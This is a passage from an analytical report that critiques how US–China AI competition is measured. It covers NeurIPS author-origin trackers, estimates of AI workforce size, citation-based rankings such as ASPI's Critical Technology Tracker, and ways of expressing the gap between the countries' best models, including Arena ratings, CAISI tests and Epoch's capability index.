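| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 69% | 68% |

The retention rates are almost the same, but the shares with a Chinese first degree differ by six points, more than the two studies' combined sampling error of about four points. The gap must come from who was included in each sample or how each team coded people, which suggests that the real uncertainty in Carnegie's shares is several points rather than one.

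The unit of sampling may explain some of the difference. The Economist's papers had about 6.6 authors each, while Carnegie's total of 25,677 authors works out at 4.4 per paper, probably because it counts a person with several papers only once. Sampling papers, as The Economist and MacroPolo did, gives prolific researchers more chances to appear than sampling people does. The 2025 edition differs from the earlier ones in this respect, although Ma and Yang state that they held to the same methodology.

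The Economist's sample gave China a lead of five points, which is within the margin of error of about 6.6 points on the cautious assumption. But its journalists also counted every paper's lead author, which involves no sampling. China had 2,152 (37%), the United States 1,810 (31%), South Korea 244, Britain 230 and Germany 210. According to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, each paper is assigned to the country where its first author works. Both publications present the result as a ranking of countries by top AI researchers, but it counts papers, so someone who led two papers counts twice. First authors are also often doctoral students, so the count favours countries with many of them.

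China led on all three measures in 2025, by five to seven points. The lead is probably real at NeurIPS, but it's narrow compared with the gap between these two countries and everyone else. City AM's headline for the same data, *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, is odd because China had more than nine times as many lead authors as Britain.

Rankings of institutions are less stable. Ma and Yang put Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third, while Google, first in 2022, has dropped out of the top three. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a different count, by the European mapping project AI World, that puts Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third. MacroPolo's method splits credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with nine authors from Tsinghua and one from Google gives Google a tenth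 of a point. AI World counts the affiliations on each paper, including authors' second affiliations, so the same paper gives Google a full entry. Google's rank therefore depends partly on whether a company gets full credit for joint work.

### A wider elite

Ma and Yang argue that using the same conference each time allows "apples-to-apples comparisons", but the number of accepted papers roughly quadrupled, from 1,428 in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. They call the conference's 25,677 authors the "Navy Seals" of the field.

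The acceptance rate stayed fairly constant, at 21.6% in 2019 and 25.7% in 2022. For 2025, NeurIPS's fact sheet (2025) lists 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or 24.5%. The other 533 papers in Carnegie's total probably come from two smaller tracks, for datasets and for position papers. The chairs of those tracks run their own review processes, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

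The standard for acceptance can change even if the acceptance rate doesn't. MacroPolo labelled these authors the "top ~20%" of AI research talent, but the rate describes only submitted papers. If many new, weaker groups start submitting, accepting a quarter of the papers may lower the bar. If the field has quadrupled in size with the same mix of ability, the elite has grown with it and the standard hasn't changed. Both have probably happened. To keep the elite at its 2019 size, a tracker would have to count only about the best 7% of 2025 submissions.

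The stricter category has also changed. MacroPolo treated researchers who wrote orals, the papers that NeurIPS selects for talks, as the "most elite", or roughly the top 2%. It traced all 955 of them for 2022, so there was no sampling error. But orals were 0.5% of submissions in 2019, 1.8% in 2022 and 0.4% in 2025. The category became more than three times as broad between the first two editions, so any change in a country's share over that period combines the country's progress with the effect of the wider definition.

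Shares also don't show growth in the number of authors. If the 2022 sample is a guide, about 5,800 of that year's authors worked in the United States, compared with about 8,800 in 2025. The number in China rose from about 3,400 to 10,400. So the American share fell by 12 points while the number of US-based authors rose by about half. The number is more useful than the share for forecasting whether American laboratories can find enough researchers.

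### Researchers who do not publish

Ma and Yang also argue that NeurIPS captures the people most likely to advance the technology. This claim was safer in 2019 than it is now, because companies decide what their researchers may publish and, as The Economist notes, America's leading talent increasingly works in secretive frontier laboratories. Chinese developers tend to release their models openly, which may encourage their staff to publish too. One of the best papers at the 2025 conference came from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models.

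Incentives in China skew the count in the same direction, because academics there often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. A researcher in Hangzhou is therefore more likely to be counted than an equally good one at a secretive company in San Francisco.

Nobody knows how many elite researchers the count misses because they don't publish. Applying each country's share to all 25,677 authors gives China about 10,400 and the United States 8,800, a difference of roughly 1,640. The two countries would be level if American companies employed about 1,640 more non-publishing researchers of this standard than Chinese companies do. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, so three or four groups of that size would close the gap. Some of those 483 work in marketing, design or management, and some of the researchers probably do publish. Even so, the number needed is small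 enough that the NeurIPS figures cannot establish which country has more elite researchers.

The staff lists that have become public also differ from each other. Of the GPT-5 contributors, 15% had at least one Chinese degree, while roughly 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China. On a leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half were described as coming from China. Each list covers a single company, and the GPT-5 list includes non-researchers, so neither can be used to correct the conference figures.

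### The 2026 sanctions dispute

The tracker's sampling frame depends on who may submit to NeurIPS and who wants to. Both came into question in March 2026. On 23 March, the San Diego-based foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions law and linked to a broad government database of sanctioned entities. The rule would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers and to stop providing academic services such as reviewing.

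The organisers reversed the rule on 27 March, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend the 2026 conference or recognise papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. It still accepted that such papers could have academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies judged them fairly.

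The association kept this position after the apology, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). One Chinese researcher told the magazine that he was still unsure whether to submit. Another, a former area chair (a senior reviewer) at NeurIPS, said that many of his peers had decided not to because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. These two anonymous accounts date from April, before the May submission deadline, and don't show how many people stayed away.

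The dispute came after the 2025 conference, so it does not affect Carnegie's latest figures, but it could easily affect the next ones. If 10% of the China-based authors who would have appeared in 2026 stayed away, and other countries' authors filled their places in proportion, China and the United States would be level again. A tracker would then show a recovery in American talent even though no researchers had moved. The Economist's projection that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 has the same weakness, because it extends a trend in conference authors that a boycott can interrupt.

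### Who stayed and who never came

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to test whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States, as the falling American share might suggest. Of the 100 researchers in the sample who had a first degree from China and were then studying or working at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

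With 100 people, the margin of error is about 7 points, or somewhat more because some were co-authors, so the true figure could be near 80%, still a large majority. The finding is compatible with Carnegie's because the two studies cover different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who had already arrived, while Carnegie's shares describe whoever published in a given year, including many younger researchers who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang draw the same distinction and worry more about new arrivals than about departures.

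Returning also seems to have become more common. The Economist found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang's group would include few of the recent graduates among these returnees.

A headcount also gives every researcher the same weight, which is a poor fit for this question. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned, founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, but he counts the same as each of the 87 who stayed.

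The follow-up also suggests how selective publication could distort the trend. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies, many of whom were at universities in 2019. If some have joined laboratories that publish little, they have dropped out of the NeurIPS counts even though they never left the United States.

### Another "Version 3.0"

A reader who searches for the tracker may find a different third edition at archivemacropolo.org, titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled "Version 3.0". Its results are nearly the reverse of Carnegie's.

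| | Carnegie China | archivemacropolo.org |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,280 | 4,622 |
| Conferences | NeurIPS 2025 | NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024, ICLR 2025 |
| Working in the US | 34% | 59% |
| First degree from China | 57% | 38% |
| China-educated researchers working in China | 69% | 11% |

In December 2025, articles on the same domain, such as *How Realistic Are Chinese University AI Ambitions?*, appeared below a notice from the MacroPolo team. The team wrote that MacroPolo had ceased operations, that the site was now an archive and would publish no new work, and that readers should go to the Paulson Institute for future research. By November 2026, the home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, described "MacroPolo Archive" as an "independent research platform" that continues to produce analysis. Ma and Yang write that MacroPolo closed in 2025 and present their own study as the new edition.

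Whoever is behind the site, its figures have problems. They are labeled as 2025 conference data, but two of the three conferences listed as sources took place in 2024. The site claims to identify all authors of accepted papers, and its methodology page, *AI Research Talent Data*, assigns the 4,622 researchers to NeurIPS 2024. The site lists 3,587 papers for that conference, which would mean 1.3 researchers per paper, compared with 4.7 in MacroPolo's 2022 sample. The site excludes purely industry authors "where possible", but that could hardly account for the difference.

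The site's two most striking numbers also match figures from the 2019 edition, when 59% of the authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. But the 11% was China's share of all authors. Among authors educated in China, 37% worked there. The site's claim that this rate fell from 16% in 2019 to 11% fits neither MacroPolo's data nor The Economist's. The home page gives the share of top researchers trained in China as 47%, MacroPolo's figure for 2022, while the tracker page gives 38%.

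If only 11% of the 38% worked in China, they would make up about 4% of the world's top researchers. In The Economist's count of lead authors a year later, China's share was 37%. The share cannot have risen that much in a year, so the site's retention figure, and any article or forecast that relies on it, cannot be used as evidence. The 59% figure is a fair description of 2019.

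## Counting AI workers and highly cited papers

The NeurIPS trackers count people by whether they had a paper accepted. There is no equally clear definition of an AI worker, so the U.S. count can be half a million or 28 million, depending on who is included.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted about 519,000 people who designed, trained, fine-tuned, scaled or deployed AI systems in March 2026. Using the centre's earlier definition, which includes whole occupations, the paper counted nearly 28 million, which is 54 times as many and about one American worker in six.

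### From job adverts to a headcount

No census has a box for AI workers, so analysts infer their number. Rathinam and Kinoshita started with experts who read 1,023 job adverts and judged that 230 were for building AI. They wrote more than 60 labelling rules from these examples, used the rules to label another 50,000 adverts, and trained a classifier on the result. Out of 484.6 million American adverts since 2010, the classifier picked 1.6 million. The last step turns adverts into people, one occupation at a time:

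AI workers = sum over occupations of (AI share of the occupation's adverts × people employed in it)

For example, 52% of adverts for data scientists were for jobs building AI, so 52 of every 100 data scientists count as AI workers. The OECD uses a similar method in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*.

Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this last step for AI jobs. Adverts reflect current hiring, so a fast-growing job makes up a larger share of adverts than of the workforce, which would make the estimate too high. But the estimate may instead be too low if it uses average advert shares since 2010. AI development made up 0.3% of adverts over that period, the same as its estimated share of workers, but 0.8% in 2025.

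The classifier did well on a test of 108 adverts, finding 43 of the 45 AI jobs and wrongly picking 7 of the 63 others. But AI jobs made up 42% of the test and only 0.3% of the full set, where even a low error rate can make many of the picks wrong. If the classifier wrongly picked just one ordinary advert in a thousand, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million adverts it picked would be mistakes.

### The estimates side by side

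Early estimates of the number of AI workers differed by more than a factor of ten. In 2017 the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated that the world had about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners. A few months later Element AI, a start-up in Montreal, estimated that there were about 22,000 AI researchers with a doctorate.

More recent counts use different sources. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Dongbi Technology Data and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) counted people who had published papers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki, a company that finds people through their papers, models and data sets. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a study for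 the Berlin think tank interface, searched 616 million professional profiles. Mortgage Professional's *Canada, US dominate global AI talent* (2026) gives a figure from the property firm CBRE, and City AM reports a comparison by the research-data company Digital Science.

| Estimate | Date of data | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2017 | Researchers and practitioners | 300,000 worldwide |
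| Element AI | 2018 | Researchers with a doctorate | 22,000 worldwide |
| Dongbi and UNIDO (Zhang) | 2015–2024 | Authors of 96,961 selected papers | US over 63,000, China 52,000 |
| Zeki (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | Authors and inventors outside China | US 220,520, India 50,460, Germany 48,520 |
| Pal and colleagues | September 2025 | Three tiers, from "AI literate" to AI researcher, without China | 1.6 million worldwide |
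| Digital Science (City AM) | Not given | "Active" AI researchers | More in China than in the US, Britain and Europe combined |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | March 2026 | People who build AI systems | US 519,000 |
| The same, earlier definition | March 2026 | Everyone in AI-related occupations | US nearly 28 million |
| CBRE (Mortgage Professional) | Mid-2026 | Technology workers with AI skills | US and Canada 751,000 |

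The definition of an AI worker can matter as much within a single study. Pal and colleagues find about 117,000 AI professionals in Germany, but only about 17,000 are in the top tier of researchers and engineers. Most of the rest are software and data professionals who may never train a neural network. Zeki counts 48,520 in Germany, nearly three times as many as in that top tier.

A language model sorted the profiles into tiers and agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test cases. Pal and colleagues argue that such errors matter less for totals than for individuals. That is true if wrong promotions and wrong demotions cancel out, but they may not, because the lower tiers are much larger than the top one. If the model wrongly promoted 5% of Germany's 75,000 software and data professionals, it would add 3,750 people to the top tier, more than a fifth of its size.

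Digital Science puts China far ahead of the United States, while Dongbi puts it behind, most likely because Dongbi's total includes anyone who published in the ten years. Its data set has only 14,786 papers for 2024, from all countries. Even if half were Chinese, 52,000 Chinese authors in that year would mean seven per paper, with nobody appearing on more than one. A ten-year total favours the country that started earlier and includes people who have left the field. The reported growth of China's workforce "from under 10,000" to 52,000 would then compare one year's authors with ten years' worth, and a running total can't fall. Digital Science's count of "active" researchers is closer to the present, as are the NeurIPS author shares in the Carnegie Endowment's latest tracker, where China also leads.

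### Canada in second place

In November 2026 several outlets reported that Canada had the second-strongest AI workforce in the world, for example in Sandle's *Canada rises to second place in global AI talent ranking* (2026). Their source was the Global Workforce Specialization Index, a composite index of 32 countries by the analytics firm Ataraxis. 商傳媒's *美國AI人才仍獨佔鰲頭 然全球競爭差距正加速縮小* (2026), a Taiwanese report of 27 August, had already reported Canada in second place with the same score of 58.3.

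| | Weight | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the AI workforce | 40% | 54.7 | 81.9 |
| Size relative to population | 35% | 39.9 | 6.6 |
| Readiness to deliver services | 25% | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 58.3 | 57.6 |

India's score for the size of its workforce is 50% higher than Canada's. Canada narrowly ranks second because its smaller population gives it a higher density score. India would overtake Canada if Ataraxis moved 1.3 percentage points of weight from density to size.

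The density score is also hard to reconcile with other data. The United States has a perfect total of 100, so its density score must also be 100, two and a half times Canada's 39.9. But Zeki reports 76 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in Canada and 65 in the United States. Ataraxis may count a broader group of workers, but a reader told that Canada is second in "AI talent" cannot tell which group that is.

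### Who is missing from LinkedIn and GitHub

Many workforce figures come from LinkedIn or from companies that collect similar profiles. Few people in China use such sites, so Pal and colleagues leave the country out of their main analysis. They stress that the omission reflects a gap in the data rather than a finding about China, and cite estimates that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai each have more than 500,000 technology workers. But they also describe a "US-India duopoly" in the volume of AI talent and put India at over 16% of the global AI workforce. Adding a hypothetical 300,000 AI professionals in China would lower India's share to about 13.5%.

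Stanford HAI's report has a similar problem. It states that the United States "is still home to more AI talent than any other country", but the data cannot support that comparison because Zeki identifies talent only outside China. The claim appears in the chapter's list of highlights, while the limitation appears in the introduction to the section on authors and inventors. 商傳媒 repeated the claim without the limitation.

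LinkedIn also sets conditions for including a country in its rankings. According to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy website, LinkedIn must cover at least 40% of the country's labour force, and the country must have at least 10 AI hires in any given month. India falls short of the first condition but is included because of its economic importance, with a warning that its figures may give an incomplete picture. Where coverage is low, LinkedIn members are probably more likely than other workers to be graduates with office jobs, which would make AI skills look more common than they are.

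India's technology minister cited Stanford's ranking for "AI penetration" at Davos. LinkedIn calculates skill penetration from the 50 skills most characteristic of each occupation. If four of the 50 for engineers are AI skills, penetration among engineers is 8%. To compare countries, LinkedIn divides a country's rate by the global average for the same occupations, leaving out occupations in which the country has no AI skills. In the note's example, if Peru had only two occupations with AI skills, LinkedIn would compare it with the world only on those two. A country's high ratio can therefore reflect only a small part of its economy.

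LinkedIn members also list their own skills. Chatham House's Holland Michel expects that some exaggerate, and he points out that more than a dozen indicators in Tortoise's index rely on LinkedIn. Exaggeration doesn't distort a ranking if it is equally common in every country, but nobody has shown that it is. Since 2023 LinkedIn has separated "AI engineering" skills, such as deep learning, from "AI literacy" skills, such as using ChatGPT. Without that split, millions of office workers could have counted as AI talent just by listing ChatGPT.

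Pal and colleagues require at least 1,000 individuals per country, yet their list of 84 includes Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which has about 100,000 inhabitants. With 1,000 AI professionals, it would have about 10 per 1,000 people, well ahead of Singapore, which the study ranks first with 6.94. Either the threshold applies to all profiles, not just AI workers, or some profiles are assigned to the wrong country. The Indian figures are also hard to reconcile. Sixteen per cent of 1.6 million is about 256,000, and Bengaluru alone has over 207,000, which would leave about 50,000 for Delhi, Hyderabad, Pune and the rest of the country.

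LinkedIn's migration figures favour small countries because they are rates per member. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates ranked second in the world in 2025, behind Luxembourg, with a net gain of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members. The United States gained 1.22 per 10,000. Its absolute gain was larger if it has more than 3.6 times as many LinkedIn members as the Emirates, and its population is about 30 times as large. The rate is a fair measure of how much migration changes a country's workforce, but it does not show where most AI workers go.

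Zeki's figures on migration look much worse for the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals were at 55% of the 2017 level in 2024 and then fell to 11%. Stricter American visa rules could explain a sharp fall. Delays in the data may also account for some of the drop, because a database that finds people through their published work will record recent arrivals late.

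Chinese developers who use domestic alternatives such as Gitee and GitCode don't appear in data from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, so Stanford HAI considers China's 11% share of AI projects on GitHub too low. The share covers only projects that at least ten users have starred, about 207,000 out of 5.6 million. Stanford HAI also changed how it locates developers. It used to rely on internet addresses, but many people in China and Hong Kong connect through foreign servers and so appeared to be elsewhere. It now uses the location they state in their profiles, but still uses internet addresses for every other country. The change probably makes China's figure more accurate, but it also means that China's share is measured differently from other countries' shares.

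### What makes a paper an AI paper

Paper counts don't rely on self-reported job titles and skills, but someone still has to decide which papers are about AI. Stanford HAI uses a classifier to match titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open research database, to 15,000 computer science topics. It finds about 258,000 AI papers in English for 2024, or 41% of all computer science papers. Dongbi's "high-quality" selection for the same year has 14,786, about one-seventeenth as many.

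Counting papers by country also requires knowing where their authors work, and OpenAlex has no usable information on this for 39% of the 2024 papers. The published shares of 17.8% for China, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States are shares of all papers, including those with no known country. Among papers with a known country, China has about 29% and the United States 12%. These would be the true shares only if the papers with missing addresses were split among countries in the same proportions as the others, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

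MacroPolo chose conference papers over citations for its talent tracker, partly because citation studies tend to give China a much larger share of the world's AI research, especially when they set a low threshold for counting a paper and cover more than 100,000 papers. Recent figures fit this pattern.

| Papers counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
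| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Machine-learning papers in the top 10% by citations, 2019–2023 | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| The 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 papers | 46 papers |

The third row comes from a different database, so the rows are not all directly comparable. China leads by more than two to one among all papers and among the top 10%, but trails slightly among the top 100, the strictest of the four tests.

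Even the American lead in the last row may depend on whether Hong Kong counts as part of China. Stanford HAI counts a paper once for every country with an author on it, and lists Hong Kong, which has 15 of the top 100 papers, separately from China. MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China. If at least six of those 15 papers have no author from the mainland, China would lead under MacroPolo's rule.

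### The Critical Technology Tracker

The best-known ranking by citations is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It covers dozens of technologies, from batteries to machine learning, and ranks countries on each by their number of "high-impact" papers over five years. A paper is high-impact if its citations put it in the top 10% for its year of publication. The comparison is within a single year because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

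ASPI takes its papers from Web of Science, a commercial database that includes only selected journals. Like MacroPolo's ranking of institutions, ASPI splits the credit for each paper equally among the authors, and it divides an author's share between institutions if she lists two.

ASPI's tracker uses keyword searches to assign papers to technologies. The searches need care because a term like "microsatellite" can mean a small satellite or a repeating stretch of DNA. ASPI keeps the search terms secret so that countries and institutions cannot manipulate later editions, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the search for machine-learning papers finds the right ones.

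| Update | Papers from | Technologies | China first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 (84%) |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 (89%) |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 (93%) |

The first row comes from ASPI (2023), and ASPI's *Our Reports* gives the date when the list later grew to 74 technologies. The number of technologies in which China ranked first rose from 37 to 69 between the first and last updates, mostly because the list got longer. China's share of first places rose by nine percentage points.

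According to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, China overtook the United States in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, in the tracker's 2026 update. ASPI also added machine learning and advanced data analytics to the AI technologies in which it sees a high risk of a Chinese monopoly, doubling the total to four. The Strategist had already listed generative AI and computer vision in December 2025.

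"Monopoly" is a strong word for what the rating measures. A technology is rated high-risk if the leading country publishes more than three times as many high-impact papers as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. In the 2019–2023 data, the leading country in machine learning had nine of the top ten institutions and published 2.4 times as many high-impact papers as the next. That ratio has since passed three. But anyone with a subscription can read a published paper, and a country can lead in papers without controlling any product based on them. Elsewhere in the article, The Strategist more carefully describes the tracker as a measure of research effort that points to future technological strength, rather than a measure of a country's present strength.

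Counting first places also treats narrow and wide leads the same. In the 2019–2023 data, the top two countries in natural language processing had 24.8% and 24.1% of high-impact papers, while the top two in electric batteries had 68.3% and 10.4%.

### Citations from home

Scientists tend to cite colleagues from their own country, which biases citation rankings if the habit is stronger in some countries than in others. ASPI calls citing one's own network "clubbing" and accepts that it can raise citation counts. It left out Chinese and Russian national citation databases partly for this reason, although papers in Web of Science can still be cited by researchers from the same country.

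The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay measured home bias across the sciences in *Paper Tiger?* (2024). They defined it as the citations a country's papers get from home beyond the number expected from how much research that country produces. Home bias was larger for China than for any other major country in nearly every field. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in the world by citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

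This result is a good reason to distrust China's exact position in a citation table, but it covers science as a whole and may not hold for AI. The correction also treats every excess domestic citation as bias, though some may be reasonable, for example when Chinese researchers work on Chinese-language text and cite one another. Foreign researchers may also overlook good Chinese papers, in which case the correction would underrate those papers.

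To judge what home bias could change, we can calculate how much of the leader's count would have to be removed before the second country drew level. The shares below are ASPI's for 2019–2023, when China led all of these fields except natural language processing.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Loss that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 36.5% | 15.4% | 58% |
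| Advanced data analytics | 33.2% | 14.4% | 57% |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 30.9% | 14.0% | 55% |
| Adversarial AI | 31.1% | 19.5% | 37% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 24.4% | 22.5% | 8% |
| Natural language processing | 24.8% | 24.1% | 3% |

Home bias could easily determine which country ranks first in chip design or natural language processing. It could explain China's lead in machine learning only if more than half of China's high-impact papers in the field owed their status to it, which is possible but would take a very strong effect. So China probably does publish more well-cited machine-learning papers than the United States, though the margin is uncertain.

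MacroPolo has other reasons to distrust citations. Survey papers are often cited because they are easy to cite, and a paper on a very narrow subject can be cited often because it is the only one. Some groups agree to cite each other. Holland Michel adds that citation data can under-represent researchers from poorer countries, who may do worse in these tables than their work deserves.

### What a fixed rule can show

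Counts can show trends even when their absolute levels are unreliable. If ASPI's tracker always overstated China's position to the same degree, the overstatement could not explain a rise. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reports that China led 3 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007 and 57 in 2019–2023. ASPI calculated both figures in the same edition, using the same technologies and search terms, and no plausible bias could produce a change that large.

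Home bias does not stay constant, though, even if people's habits do. Suppose Chinese authors cite a Chinese paper h times as often as foreign authors do, and let s be China's share of the world's papers. Compared with a world without home bias, a Chinese paper's citations rise by a factor of

1 + s × (h − 1)

If h is 2, the factor is 1.05 when China publishes 5% of papers and 1.35 when it publishes 35%. Because the advantage grows with a country's share of papers, a citation count overstates the country's growth as well as its size. In this example, the effect would add nearly 30% to the apparent rise in citations per paper. That is far too little to explain a move from 3 first places to 57, but enough to matter for a change of three first places between one update and the next.

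Short-term changes in the tracker are less reliable for another reason. Successive five-year windows share four years, so the 2026 update differs from the previous one mainly because papers from 2025 replaced those from 2020. The newest papers have had little time to be cited, so a few citations may be enough to put one in the top 10%.

Even under a fixed rule, a country's share can also change because the database changed. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of AI papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, but the share of papers with no known country jumped to 39% that year, probably because of changes in OpenAlex's records. The American share of citations fell only slightly, from 13.0% to 12.6%.

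## Comparing countries by their best models

A country can publish many papers and train many researchers without having a leading model, so testing the models is a more direct way to compare countries. Since the United States and China develop nearly all frontier models, the usual comparison is between the best American model and the best Chinese one, with the gap given as a percentage, in points or in months.

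Newspapers mostly report the gap between the US and China as a percentage. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's latest AI Index Report. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called this the lowest on record. Taken at face value, these figures mean the gap more than doubled between April and July, although the headlines said it was closing.

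### What 39 points mean

The 2.7% comes from Arena, which turns its users' votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale for chess players. If d is the difference between two models' ratings, users should prefer the higher-rated one with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The top American model is rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. With a gap of 39 points, users would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

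The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so if Arena raised or lowered every model's rating by 1,000 points, the predictions would stay the same but the percentage would change.

| Scale | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap as a share of the Chinese rating | US answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 1,000 points added | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
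| 1,000 points subtracted | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| 1,400 points subtracted | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem. A 20°C day is not twice as warm as a 10°C day, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Neither scale starts at a natural zero, so ratios between its values are not meaningful.

The share of test questions a model answers correctly does have a natural zero, but it depends on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The table compares some of the results CAISI (2026) published for DeepSeek with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

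| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Shortfall as a share of GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% | 9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 42% |
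| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The gap between the same two models can be anything from zero to 55%. If the figures from Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily are ratios of test scores, changing the mix of tests could move them as much as a new Chinese model could.

### Measuring the lag in months

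Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of the missing zero. The lag is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. To estimate it, an evaluator has to put models that rarely took the same tests on a single scale.

CAISI and Epoch AI both build such a scale with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

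p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), with equal weight for each of five subject areas. It then rescaled the capabilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI also calls these Elo points, but they measure success on tasks, not users' votes, so the 460 points cannot be compared with Arena's 39. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

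The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and gives each benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty D, because some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others:

p = σ(α(C − D))

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a method for estimating a model's capability. On the resulting index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its data run to December 2025.

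The measured lag also depends on which American model is used for comparison. A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the American model just below overstates the lag, while counting from the one just above understates it. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 of April (146.8). The lag was therefore about four months counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about three counting from o3. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines, and CAISI also fits such lines.

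Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model in late 2025, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. American models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers nearly a year of American progress. Its upper end is above the score of GPT-5.2, released that December.

### The estimates for 2026

Most estimates from 2026 compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones that only the developer can run. Chinese companies developed the leading open-weight models of 2026, but this is still not quite a comparison of China with the United States. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the spring, gives some reassurance, because its results from mid-2024 onwards hardly changed when only Chinese models were included.

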